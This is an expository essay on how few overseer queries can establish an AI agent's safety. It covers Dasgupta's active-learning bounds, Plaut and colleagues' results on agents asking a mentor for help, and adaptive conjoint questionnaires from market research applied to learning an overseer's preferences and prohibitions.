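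A deliberate attempt to provoke misbehavior can also provide as much evidence as many random tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a campaign that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign is run once and doesn't succeed, that is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts, assuming that an unsafe model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on 1 in 2,000. The same result would be much weaker evidence if the campaign would succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time. The calculation therefore requires the campaign's success rates against both kinds of model, and there is little basis for estimating either rate for a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

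### Dasgupta's circle

Unlike random testing, active selection uses earlier answers to choose the next question, which for some problems greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose an assistant may delete files below a certain size but none above it. A developer can sort 10,000 files by size, ask an overseer whether the assistant may delete the middle one, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat. This binary search finds the boundary in about 14 questions, whereas random questions would need thousands to locate it as precisely.

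*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) starts from a boundary on a line like this one, then shows that the advantage can disappear in two dimensions. The cases are now points around a circle, and each possible rule is a straight line with allowed cases on one side and forbidden cases on the other. One rule allows every case. Each of the others cuts off and forbids one small slice of the circle, which contains a share ε of the cases. The circle has room for 1/ε non-overlapping slices.

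A query about a point in one slice reveals whether that slice is forbidden and nothing about the others. Until a query lands in the forbidden slice, every answer is "allowed", so an adaptive method has no advantage over a fixed list of questions. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the forbidden slice is equally likely to be any of them, a developer who asks about each slice once needs about 5,000 queries for a 50% chance of finding it and 9,500 for a 95% chance. Random queries would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Good selection therefore reduces the number of queries by about two-thirds here, whereas in the file-size problem it reduced thousands of queries to 14.

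Dasgupta generalizes this to any set of rules with the same structure. Suppose N alternative rules each differ from a reference rule on more than a fraction ε of the cases, and no two of them differ from it on the same case. Any method that reaches an error of ε for all these rules must then use at least N queries for some of them, however many unlabeled cases it has. Exceptions to company policy can easily have this structure. For example, one folder may be under a legal hold that no answer about the other folders would reveal.

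The problem is easier if the forbidden region is large. If it covers 5% of the cases, random queries hit it after about 20 attempts on average, and binary search then finds its two edges with about 14 queries each. The hard part is finding the first forbidden case, so other ways of finding one can be valuable even if they don't measure how common such cases are.

Unusual cases can also help. Dasgupta adds a second circle that supplies only a tiny share of the data, placed so that a rule cutting a tiny slice off the first circle cuts the second in half. A few queries on the second circle then show where to look on the first. Similarly, a far-fetched scenario may reveal a principle that everyday cases almost never test, provided the same principle governs both. If such cases make up a share τ of the data, a developer has to look through about 1/τ unlabeled cases to find one, but a developer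 who can write scenarios doesn't have to search for them.

The lower bound also applies only to questions about single cases. If an overseer could reliably answer "Would you forbid any of these 5,000 cases?", about 14 such questions would be enough to find the slice. But to answer correctly, the overseer would have to think of the one exception among thousands of cases.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008), in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, object that bounds like Dasgupta's count the queries needed both to find a good rule and to prove that it is good. Finding one can take far fewer. Suppose the forbidden cases form one interval on a line, or there are none. A learner can start by guessing that there are none, query at random until it finds a forbidden case, and then search for the interval's edges. If nothing is forbidden, its first guess is already right. If the interval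 covers a share w of the cases, the learner needs about 1/w queries to find it and then only a few more for each gain in precision. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for a very broad range of problems, the number of queries eventually grows more slowly than 1/ε as the target error ε shrinks.

This reply is good for someone who wants accuracy, but much less useful to someone who fears a rare catastrophe. In the theorem, 1/w is a constant because the target rule stays fixed while ε shrinks. If 1 in 10,000 inputs is forbidden, that constant is 10,000. The learner that guesses "nothing is forbidden" may be right, but its developer can't know that before deploying it.

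All of this assumes that overseers' answers fit one of the candidate rules perfectly. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) drops that assumption. Its bound on the number of labels is never worse than the usual bound for learning from random examples, and is exponentially better for some combinations of rules and data.

### Asking for help during the task

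In Dasgupta's circle example, a developer has to find the forbidden slice in advance, but an agent that can ask for help while it works needs answers only about the cases it meets. Plaut and colleagues study whether a small number of queries is then enough.

At each step their agent sees an input, which describes its situation, and either acts or queries the mentor, an overseer with a fixed policy who answers with the action that policy prescribes. The payoffs are the chances μₜ of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and the agent tries to maximize their product. Regret compares this product with the mentor's:

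regret = (μ₁ × … × μ_T under the mentor's actions) − (μ₁ × … × μ_T under the agent's actions)

The agent never observes the payoffs, so all its feedback comes from the mentor. In practice, people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. A run of 1,000 deletions without an incident is certain if deletions are harmless, and still 90% likely if each carries a 1-in-10,000 risk.

Plaut and colleagues want two things as the number of steps T grows: the regret should approach zero, and so should the share of steps on which the agent asks. To make this possible, they need some link between situations. Their assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor chose in situation x′ is nearly as safe in a similar situation x:

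|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

With L = 1, using an answer from a situation 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

### Why a few queries can still end in catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any agent that queries a share of inputs shrinking toward zero has worst-case regret approaching 1. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them, and L, in advance.

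The proof resembles Dasgupta's circle. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into equal sections, and a coin flip determines which of two actions is safe in each one. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

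The proof uses an intermediate number of sections, the square root of queries × steps. With too few sections, the agent could query them all. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that, for L = 1, the agent would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

For example, suppose an agent takes a million steps with only 100 queries, so there are 10,000 sections, and L = 1. At least 9,900 sections never receive a query. The agent guesses wrong on about half its steps, and each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These 500,000 risks add up to 12.5, which leaves a chance of about 4 in a million of avoiding catastrophe. No single action looks alarming, and a test that measured only the average risk per step would show a tiny risk.

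### When the mentor's policy is simple enough

The construction works because the mentor's policy can become more complex as the task gets longer. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, which they define using two measures from learning theory.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the result holds for any sequence of inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of policies that each set a single size limit has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing sizes in the range where the learner is still unsure. If only the VC dimension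 is finite, the result also requires smooth inputs, meaning that the adversary can choose only a spread-out distribution for each input, not the exact input.

The algorithm combines two kinds of query:

1. It keeps a list of candidate policies with a weight on each. On randomly selected steps it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. On the other steps it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
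3. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor, asked for help, chose that same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks for help again. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random queries limit how often the agent's proposal differs from the mentor's action. Because they do not depend on the agent's confidence, they can correct confident errors that a rule based on uncertainty would miss. The similarity check limits the harm from each remaining difference. Multiplying the two limits gives the bound on regret.

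If n numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table applies these formulas to a million steps. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures show how the bounds scale but do not predict a real agent's behavior.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a query | Excess chance of catastrophe |
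|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

With ten dimensions, the agent would have to work about two million times as long to halve the last figure. A language model's internal description of a situation typically has thousands of dimensions. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle learn safely while asking questions less and less often, but it gives no useful number of queries for a system with that many dimensions.

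For one-dimensional problems, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm with explicit constants. It divides the line into short intervals and asks the mentor the first time it enters each one. After it has used an interval often, it splits that interval and asks again. Suppose L = 1 and the mentor's policy changes only once along a line of length 1, as with a size limit for deletions. If the agent starts with 20,000 intervals, it needs at most 100,000 queries over a million steps, and its chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most 1 percentage point.

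A binary search would find that one boundary to within a millionth in about 20 queries. The agent here can't use one, because it has to act on whatever cases arrive rather than choose which to ask about, and it isn't told how many boundaries there are. If a developer knows that a rule has such a simple form, asking about it before deployment takes far fewer queries than having the agent learn it afterward.

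### Environments with no way back

In the first model, the agent and mentor face the same sequence of inputs, so an agent that gets itself into a bad situation is compared only with what the mentor would do from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a stricter comparison. It runs the agent and mentor separately from the same starting state and compares their total rewards. Actions now determine which state comes next, some states have no way out, and the agent also has to earn reward.

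In its simplest example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent cannot tell which is which, and it cannot undo its choice. If the mentor picks the good action and the agent picks the bad one, the agent's regret is T − 1, almost the largest possible.

The first of the proof's three stages takes a standard learning algorithm that receives the right answer at every step and restricts it to learning from queries made at random times. If it queries on one step in ten, the bound on its mistakes is ten times the bound for the standard algorithm run for a tenth as many steps. The second stage adds the similarity check, which turns a bound on the number of mistakes into a bound on the chance of catastrophe.

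The third stage shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it behaves the same whatever they represent, and the guarantee covers all of them at once. The proof can therefore define "catastrophe" as ending up in any chosen group of states, so the agent's chance of being in that group stays close to the mentor's. Since the agent also takes similar actions there, its total reward over T steps falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe.

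The resulting guarantee is that the average shortfall per step approaches zero. That standard usually permits occasional ruinous mistakes, but it is stricter here because a permanent mistake lowers the reward on every later step. If the average shortfall is below 1%, the agent can have only about a 1% chance of making the irreversible choice at the start. A disaster that leaves later rewards intact, such as leaking a customer's data, would still lose the agent at most one step's reward. Only the separate guarantee from the second stage covers such a disaster.

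The number of queries can still be high. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the new bound works out to queries on 53% of steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper describes its bounds as "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and suggests giving the agent existing data to start from, so it doesn't have to learn everything through queries.

### Whether the assumptions hold

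Asking few questions is unsafe when danger can be confined to a small set of situations that answers about other situations do not reveal. It can be safe when similar situations carry similar risks, the overseer's policy has a simple enough form, and the agent stops to ask before acting in an unfamiliar situation. The overseer's answers must also be correct.

The guarantees hold even if the mentor makes mistakes, but they ensure only that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor. If the mentor's choices have a 1-in-10,000 risk of causing a catastrophe at each step, an agent with zero regret still has a 63% chance of causing one over 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

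A fixed policy also means the mentor's thousandth answer is as careful as the first. Real overseers get tired and miss some harmful actions even when alert. If frequent queries make them careless, asking more often can reduce safety, which cannot happen in these models. The agent also applies mistaken answers to similar situations later.

One response is to treat answers as evidence and correct them before using them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) analyzes a system that learns which experts' answers are worth requesting while it learns how to correct them. Its guarantee assumes that one fixed formula for each expert gives the best correction across contexts. Such a formula could correct for an overseer who is always too lenient about deletions, but it could correct for fatigue only if the system recorded something that tracks it, such as how many requests the overseer had already answered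 that day.

The mentor also has to be available. Plaut studied an agent that can abstain but has no mentor to ask. If every input is far from anything familiar, this agent cannot safely discover where acting would be beneficial, so its average shortfall cannot approach zero.

Knowing the policy class may be the least realistic requirement. The algorithm's candidates have to include the mentor's policy or a very close approximation. In the one-dimensional case with L = 1, suppose the best candidate disagrees with the mentor on 1% of a million steps. The similarity check limits the extra risk from each disagreement to about 1 in 10,000, but over 10,000 disagreements the bound adds up to 1, which is no guarantee because no probability exceeds 1. Nobody has a list of simple policies that is sure to contain a particular overseer's judgment about every action an office assistant might take.

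The similarity assumption matters most, because the agent relies on it whenever it acts without asking. Plaut and colleagues prove that their goal is unreachable without an assumption of this kind, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on X-rays, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone would be wrong, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent must calculate distances to earlier situations perfectly, though it doesn't have to know L or build the whole measure. The paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist.

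A poor distance measure can quickly eliminate the guaranteed reduction in queries. Suppose two folders are 0.001 apart by the agent's measure, and an action that is safe in one is certain to be catastrophic in the other. L must then be at least 1,000. In the earlier example with 100,000 queries, the 1% bound on excess risk becomes 1,000%, which is meaningless. Restoring the 1% bound would take about 32 times as many intervals. The bound on queries would then exceed the number of steps, so it would no longer rule out asking at every step.

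*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) avoids the need to measure similarity between situations. Its agent considers a very broad range of hypotheses about the world and returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not trigger any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has triggered it. This guarantee still depends on the mentor and covers only disasters that are simple to describe. The paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

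A developer can test a similarity measure by sampling cases where the agent would reuse an earlier answer and asking an overseer about each one. The 3/n bound applies to this audit too, so to show that at most 1 in 10,000 reused answers is dangerous, the developer needs about 30,000 queries with no dangerous case among them, unless they have independent reason to believe that the measure tracks danger.

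## What adaptive questionnaires achieved in market research

Market researchers also have to learn from few answers. A respondent may answer a dozen or two questions about a product with ten features, from which the analyst has to estimate ten or more partworths. Some questionnaires therefore base each question on the respondent's earlier answers. Researchers have tested these questionnaires in simulations and on real customers, measuring how accurately they recover partworths or predict choices. The tests show how much active selection helps when the answers come from people, though none of them measured severe harm.

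### Adaptive Conjoint Analysis

*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) examines how Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a program from Sawtooth Software, picks questions. ACA had by then been in wide use for more than 25 years. It first asks respondents how important each feature is to them and uses these "self-explicated" ratings as provisional partworths. It then shows pairs of products, and the respondent says which is better and by how much, on a numerical scale. After each answer, ACA updates the partworths and applies utility balance to that respondent by looking for a new pair whose options have nearly equal estimated value.

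Suppose an overseer's ratings of an office assistant give provisional partworths of 50 for being able to undo its actions, 45 for speed and 12 for neat formatting. The most balanced pair is an assistant whose actions can be undone against a fast one, with a predicted gap of 5. The overseer prefers the first by 17. ACA updates the partworths by least squares:

change in partworths = M x × (answer − predicted answer) / (1 + xᵀM x)

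Here x lists the differences between the two options. M is the inverse of I + XᵀX, where X lists the earlier comparisons and the identity matrix I stands for the initial ratings. For the first comparison, M is I and xᵀx is 2, so the surprise of 12 moves each of the two partworths by 12/3 = 4. Undoing rises to 54 and speed falls to 41. The most balanced pair is now undoing (54) against speed plus formatting (53), so ACA asks about that pair next.

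One argument for balanced questions is that close choices make people answer more carefully. Hauser and Toubia found no sign of this in data from a study of laptop bags. Answers to ACA's questions contained 16% more response error than answers to a fixed, "orthogonal" set, in which the features vary independently.

Another argument for balanced pairs, that easy questions yield little information, is true of choices, but a numerical rating can be informative even when one option is much preferred. Ratings of balanced pairs also reveal little about the partworths' overall size, though they show how partworths compare with each other. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than the fixed set, meaning that they gave less precise estimates of the partworths.

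### Cutting down a region of possible partworths

The polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues uses only respondents' choices between options. It starts with every set of partworths a respondent might have and uses each choice to rule some out. If an overseer picks an assistant whose actions can be undone over a faster one whose actions can't, the method discards every set in which speed is worth more than the ability to undo actions. With two features, the remaining possibilities form a polygon, and with more features, a polyhedron.

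A question should split this region roughly in half, but some halves are more useful than others. When the region is long and thin, the analyst already knows one combination of partworths well and another poorly. Cutting lengthwise would leave two even thinner slivers, while cutting across the longest axis halves the largest remaining uncertainty. The method finds such a question in four steps:

1. Find the region's center, defined as the point with the largest geometric mean distance to the boundaries, and approximate the region by an ellipsoid around it.
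2. Find the ellipsoid's longest axis and the two points where that axis meets the edge of the region. Each point is an extreme set of partworths that still fits every answer.
3. For each point, design the option that a person with those partworths would want most, within a budget that makes the two options about equally attractive to someone at the center.
4. Show both options, and discard the partworths that the choice contradicts.

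If an overseer's answers so far are consistent with caring almost entirely about being able to undo actions or almost entirely about speed, the next question offers a slow assistant whose actions can be undone and a fast one whose actions can't. Questions with four options use the two longest axes of the range of preferences still possible. Only someone at the center of that range would find the options equally good, so most respondents have a clear favorite.

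The executive education study asked each respondent 12 such questions, and 95% of those who started the choice section finished it. After any number of questions, the estimated partworths correctly predicted about a quarter of the remaining answers. That is no better than chance with four options, as expected if the method chooses questions whose answers it can't predict. The school could use only one method, so the study couldn't show whether it beats the alternatives, but it does show that the method works smoothly with real people.

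### Allowing for wrong answers

The polyhedral method treats every answer as correct. If an overseer misreads the first question and picks the wrong assistant, the method rules out the overseer's true partworths, and no later answer can restore them.

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, replaced elimination with weighting. They assume that respondents pick the option they truly prefer with a fixed probability a. For a balanced question with two options, the updated belief is then

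(2a − 1) × (the half that fits the answer) + (2 − 2a) × (the whole earlier region)

If a is 0.9, the half of the earlier region that fits the answer gets a weight of 80%, and the whole earlier region gets 20%. Half of that 20% lies in the rejected half, so that half keeps a 10% probability, which is the chance that the answer was wrong. The next question splits this weighted mixture across its longest axis. The number of regions doubles with every answer, reaching 65,536 after 16 questions, so the program concentrates on the regions with the most weight and stops at a time limit.

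The ellipsoidal method of Sauré and Vielma avoids this growth by describing beliefs with a single normal distribution, whose region of likely partworths is an ellipsoid. The exact belief is no longer normal after a logit choice, so the method replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Computing them requires only a one-dimensional integral, however many features there are.

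For instance, suppose the gap in value between two options has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the overseer's scale is 1. After the overseer picks the first option, the mean rises to about 1.2 and the standard deviation falls to about 1.6. That leaves a 22% chance that the overseer really prefers the second option, whereas the original polyhedral method would rule this out.

The ellipsoidal method then uses D-optimality to choose the next pair quickly enough for a live questionnaire. In Sauré and Vielma's numerical experiments, it estimated partworths and predicted choices better than the polyhedral methods, even when its prior had the wrong population average.

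### How much adaptation gained

Toubia and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions by simulating 1,000 respondents in each condition. Each respondent answered 16 questions, each with four options that varied on four features. They then estimated partworths with hierarchical Bayes, which uses each person's own answers but pulls the estimates toward the population average. The table gives root-mean-square error as a fraction of the average size of a partworth. The last two columns show how often the estimates predicted a respondent's favorite option in new questions.

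| Simulated respondents | Error: random questions | Error: fixed questions | Error: polyhedral | Correct: random | Correct: polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent, varied tastes | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.928 | 53.8% | 52.7% |
| Inconsistent, similar tastes | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.033 | 42.1% | 41.8% |
| Consistent, varied tastes | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.570 | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistent, similar tastes | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.418 | 75.0% | 76.1% |

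When respondents were consistent, polyhedral questions gave 30% to 40% less error than fixed ones but only 4% to 6% less than random ones. They did slightly worse than random questions when respondents were inconsistent, and they made little difference to predictions in any condition. Asking 16 questions instead of 8 helped more, making the estimates about 25% more accurate.

Random questions did well partly because different people got different questions, which gave hierarchical Bayes more information about the population. When Toubia and colleagues instead estimated each person's partworths from that person's answers alone, polyhedral questions reduced error by a third for consistent respondents and by 9% to 21% for inconsistent ones. Adaptation may therefore be more useful to a developer who must learn one owner's wishes than to one who can pool answers from many similar overseers.

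Toubia, Hauser and Garcia ran similar simulations with only eight questions per respondent. The errors below again come from hierarchical Bayes, but they aren't directly comparable with those above because the inconsistent respondents had twice the scale and the estimation used more information about which levels people liked least.

| Simulated respondents | Random | Fixed | Polyhedral | Allowing for errors | Allowing for errors, with prior knowledge |
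|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent, varied tastes | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.584 |
| Inconsistent, similar tastes | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.630 | 0.612 | 0.595 |
| Consistent, varied tastes | 0.583 | 0.562 | 0.497 | 0.487 | 0.448 |
| Consistent, similar tastes | 0.489 | 0.450 | 0.441 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

In this simulation, adaptive questions beat random ones in every condition. Adaptive questions that allowed for errors in the answers reduced the average estimation error by 5% to 17% relative to random questions, and adding prior knowledge raised the reduction to between 8% and 23%. But the simulation assumed perfect pretest information when setting the error rate, and the prior approximated the true spread of tastes. A developer who has to guess the error rate and the prior would probably gain less.

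Real respondents seem to fall between the two simulated extremes of consistency. In the executive education study, the estimated size of partworths, which is larger for more consistent respondents, averaged 1.5. In the 16-question simulation, the size was 0.5 for the inconsistent respondents and 3 for the consistent ones.

Two field tests checked predictions against choices with something at stake. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues randomly assigned 330 people to different questionnaires about laptop bags. Each person then received $100, bought one of five bags and kept the change. The results favored a polyhedral method designed for numerical ratings. In accompanying simulations, this method was best or tied for best with few questions, but fixed questions did better in some conditions with many. Hauser and Toubia cite a comparison in which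 a hybrid questionnaire, one-third polyhedral and two-thirds ACA, did no better than ACA alone.

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia ran the other field test with 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of ten choice questions selected by different methods, with two random questions after each set to check predictions. They then ranked six cases of wine, with a 1-in-200 chance of winning one, except in Australia, where the ranking was hypothetical for legal reasons. The new methods looked promising compared with existing ones, but the test did not compare them with selecting questions at random. Both field tests also scored how well the models predicted people's favorites. On this score, a model that confused two good wines would lose as much as one that recommended something the person could never accept.

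### Why balanced questions overstate small partworths

An adaptive questionnaire can also distort its own estimates. Hauser and Toubia trace the problem in ACA to the "winner's curse", in which an auction's winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the pair that looks most balanced is often one whose gap looks too small because of earlier errors.

Suppose an overseer's true partworths are 60 for undoing and 50 for speed, and the first answer is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The true gap is 10, so the reported gap is either 30 or −10. ACA then asks about the feature that looks less valuable, because comparing an assistant that has it with one that doesn't gives the smaller predicted gap. For simplicity, let that second answer be accurate:

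- If the reported gap is 30, ACA asks about speed and learns that it is worth 50. Undoing then comes out at 50 + 30 = 80.
- If the reported gap is −10, ACA asks about undoing and learns that it is worth 60. Speed then comes out at 60 + 10 = 70.

The estimates average 70 for undoing and 60 for speed, each 10 too high. The error is 17% of the larger true partworth and 20% of the smaller one. Hauser and Toubia prove more generally that, with two features, utility balance biases both estimates upward, and the smaller one by a larger percentage.

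They illustrate it with 1,000 simulated respondents who have identical tastes in laptop bags and answer 20 questions each. The table below shows some of the results, with the estimates rescaled in the last column to remove the overall inflation.

| Feature | True partworth | ACA estimate | Error | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | +18.1% | +5.6% |
| Price cut of $30 | 20 | 23.6 | +18.0% | +5.6% |
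| Closure | 40 | 45.0 | +12.4% | +0.6% |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | +11.6% | −0.2% |

Analysts convert partworths into money by comparing them with the partworth for price. The boot is truly worth 100/20 × $30 = $150, but the estimates give 111.6/23.6 × $30, or about $142. A company that could make the boot for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

Further simulations support the explanation. When Hauser and Toubia kept ACA's questions but redrew the errors in the answers, later questions no longer depended on past errors, and the bias became insignificant. In another simulation, the overall bias was 4.2 with utility balance and 0.1 without it.

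The evidence from real customers is weaker. In the laptop study, partworths were 42% larger on average among the 80 people who answered ACA's questions than among the 88 who answered fixed ones. But the difference was not significantly greater for small partworths, and the two groups may have had somewhat different tastes. Hauser and Toubia consider the practical effect modest, about the size of ordinary response error.

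Pooling people with different tastes can reverse the bias. Suppose respondents' partworths for two features are each spread evenly between 20 and 80, and everyone answers without error. The first question reveals which feature a respondent values less, and the second asks about that one. Each feature's value then comes only from people who value it less than the other feature, so the second answers average 40 instead of 50. In a simulation with varied tastes, Hauser and Toubia found that pooled estimates were 41% too low on average.

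Other adaptive questionnaires may not share ACA's bias. Hauser and Toubia simulated adaptive polyhedral choice questions and found no significant difference in bias between these and fixed questions. Overseers who compare chatbot responses usually make choices too, so ACA's bias may not carry over to them.

### When an analyst can ignore how the questions arose

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that a correct analysis can ignore the selection rule once the answers are in. They rely on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information the data contain about the partworths is in the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible set of partworths. For an adaptive questionnaire, this is the product over all questions of

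P(answer | question, partworths) × P(question | earlier questions and answers)

The second factor does not depend on the partworths, because the program chooses each question using only the respondent's earlier answers. The factor therefore multiplies the likelihood of every possible set of partworths by the same amount, and dropping it does not change which sets are most plausible.

This argument is consistent with Hauser and Toubia's arithmetic, which concerns how far off the estimates would be on average if one repeated the survey many times. Liu, Otter and Allenby ask what to conclude from the one survey that took place. When errors are normally distributed, least squares gives the maximum likelihood estimate, so using the likelihood does not by itself remove the average bias from a short questionnaire. A Bayesian analysis also uses prior beliefs, so it would treat a surprising gap of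 30 as partly an error. If those beliefs match the population, the estimates are right on average among people who gave the same answers, however the program chose the questions.

According to *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020), estimates from an adaptive questionnaire approach the true values with enough data, provided that the first questions don't depend on the respondent's preferences, the analysis includes every answer that influenced a later question, and the model of how people answer is correct.

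They tested the second requirement by simulating 10,000 people who each saw 16 menus of travel plans. The first two menus were random, and a recommender system chose the rest based on each person's earlier choices. The estimates had no significant bias when the analysis included all the menus. When it left out the first two and used only the third, the estimated average value of access to public transit was 1.91, when the true value was 1.00. Adding all the later menus corrected that estimate, but the estimated average value of having any plan was still −0.42 instead of −0.50.

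Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia left out the self-explicated ratings, which had influenced the choice of questions. Hauser and Toubia confirm this for the laptop illustration in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*. But the simulation with an overall bias of 4.2 used ACA's estimation method, which starts from those ratings, so leaving them out can't fully explain the bias.

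A developer can easily break the second requirement by using a first round of queries to find interesting cases and then training the reward model only on the second round. The third requirement is harder to meet, because no reward model describes people's answers perfectly. For example, fatigue can change how consistently people answer as a survey goes on, so Danaf and colleagues suggest letting the scale vary with the question's position.

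### What happens to a severe feature that rarely decides a choice

The bias Hauser and Toubia describe would make a severe harm look slightly less important than it is. In their illustration, the largest partworth is 10 times the smallest, but the estimated ratio is about 9.5. A 5% error would rarely matter for a decision about a catastrophe, where possible losses can differ by a factor of a thousand.

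A bigger problem is that balanced questions stop measuring a feature once the other features combined can't balance it. The assistant in the earlier example had provisional partworths of 50 for undoing, 45 for speed and 12 for formatting, which add up to 107. Suppose a fourth feature, keeping the company's records safe, has a true partworth of 10,000. If the overseer's initial rating puts safe records at 80, ACA may compare them with undoing and speed together, and the answers will raise the estimate. But once the estimate is well above 107, every pair that differs on safe records looks unbalanced, so a rule that selects balanced pairs will favor other questions, and the estimate can stay near 1% of the true value.

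Numerical ratings could in principle reveal the full gap, but a rating scale has a maximum. Choices reveal less, because when each feature is either present or absent, a choice shows only whether one group of partworths adds up to more than another. Whether safe records are worth 108 or 10,000, the overseer will choose them over everything else combined, so even perfectly consistent answers can't distinguish the two values. The polyhedral method has no further question that would split the region between them.

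Valuing safe records at 108 or at 10,000 leads to the same choices among options like those in the questionnaire, but it can lead to different choices when the assistant has to weigh a risk. Suppose a fast method has a 2% chance of losing the records. If safe records are worth 108, the expected loss is about 2, far less than the 45 gained from speed, and the assistant goes ahead. If they are worth 10,000, the expected loss is 200 and it should not go ahead.

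One remedy is to state the probability of harm in the question. A fast assistant with a 1-in-200 chance of losing the records has an expected value of 45 − 50 = −5 compared with a slow, safe one. The two options are close in value, so the overseer's choice between them is informative. This method works only if the overseer has a real sense of how 1 in 200 differs from 1 in 2,000.

Pulling estimates toward a population average can also hide a severe feature. If only one overseer knows that certain files are under a legal hold, hierarchical Bayes may treat that overseer's strong preference as partly noise. This helps when the overseer is mistaken, but here it would weaken the only answer that takes the legal hold into account.

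### Asking for rules instead of trade-offs

When a plan's score is a sum of partworths, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. If losing the records subtracts 10,000 points and each minute saved adds 1, saving a little over 10,000 minutes, about a week, justifies losing them. An owner who says "never delete files under a legal hold" does not intend that exception. An assistant that searches many plans for the highest total may find one that appears to save that much time, perhaps because the assistant has overestimated the savings.

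A screening rule describes such an instruction better. The assistant first rejects every option with a forbidden feature, then chooses among the rest by adding up their partworths. No benefit can make up for breaking the rule, so nobody has to estimate how bad a violation would be. Deciding that a feature is forbidden takes far less information than measuring a partworth of 10,000.

The simplest way to find these rules is to ask which features would be unacceptable whatever else an option offered. Some people will say "unacceptable" when they only dislike a feature. A follow-up question can test this by offering the feature together with the best levels of everything else. If the overseer accepts that option, the feature belongs in the sum of partworths. If they refuse it, a prohibition describes their preference better.

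In 2011, Daria Dzyabura and John Hauser developed an adaptive method for respondents who use such rules. As Sauré and Vielma describe it, the method chooses the question with the largest information gain. When there are too many questions to score each one, it uses a criterion similar to utility balance.

One question can test several possible rules. As a simplified example, suppose an assistant's actions can have ten features, each with an independent 10% chance of being forbidden. Asking about a single feature yields 0.47 bits on average. Asking whether an action with seven of them would be acceptable yields almost one bit, because the chance of a "yes" is 0.9⁷, or 48%. A "yes" shows that all seven are allowed, and after a "no" the developer can ask about smaller groups to find the cause.

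A group question like this would have made Dasgupta's hidden slice easy to find, but it has the same difficulty, since the overseer must notice the one forbidden feature among seven. If the program treated answers as certain, a mistaken "yes" would permanently clear the forbidden feature, so it may be worth getting a second, independent answer about any feature that could destroy the company's records. Information gain also ignores severity, so a developer would have to weight the questions by the loss from a missing rule.

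Rules can also depend on combinations of features. An owner may let an assistant read payroll files and send emails, but forbid it from emailing payroll files to anyone outside the company. Questions about single features would miss this prohibition. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, and an answer about one pair may not help predict answers about the others.

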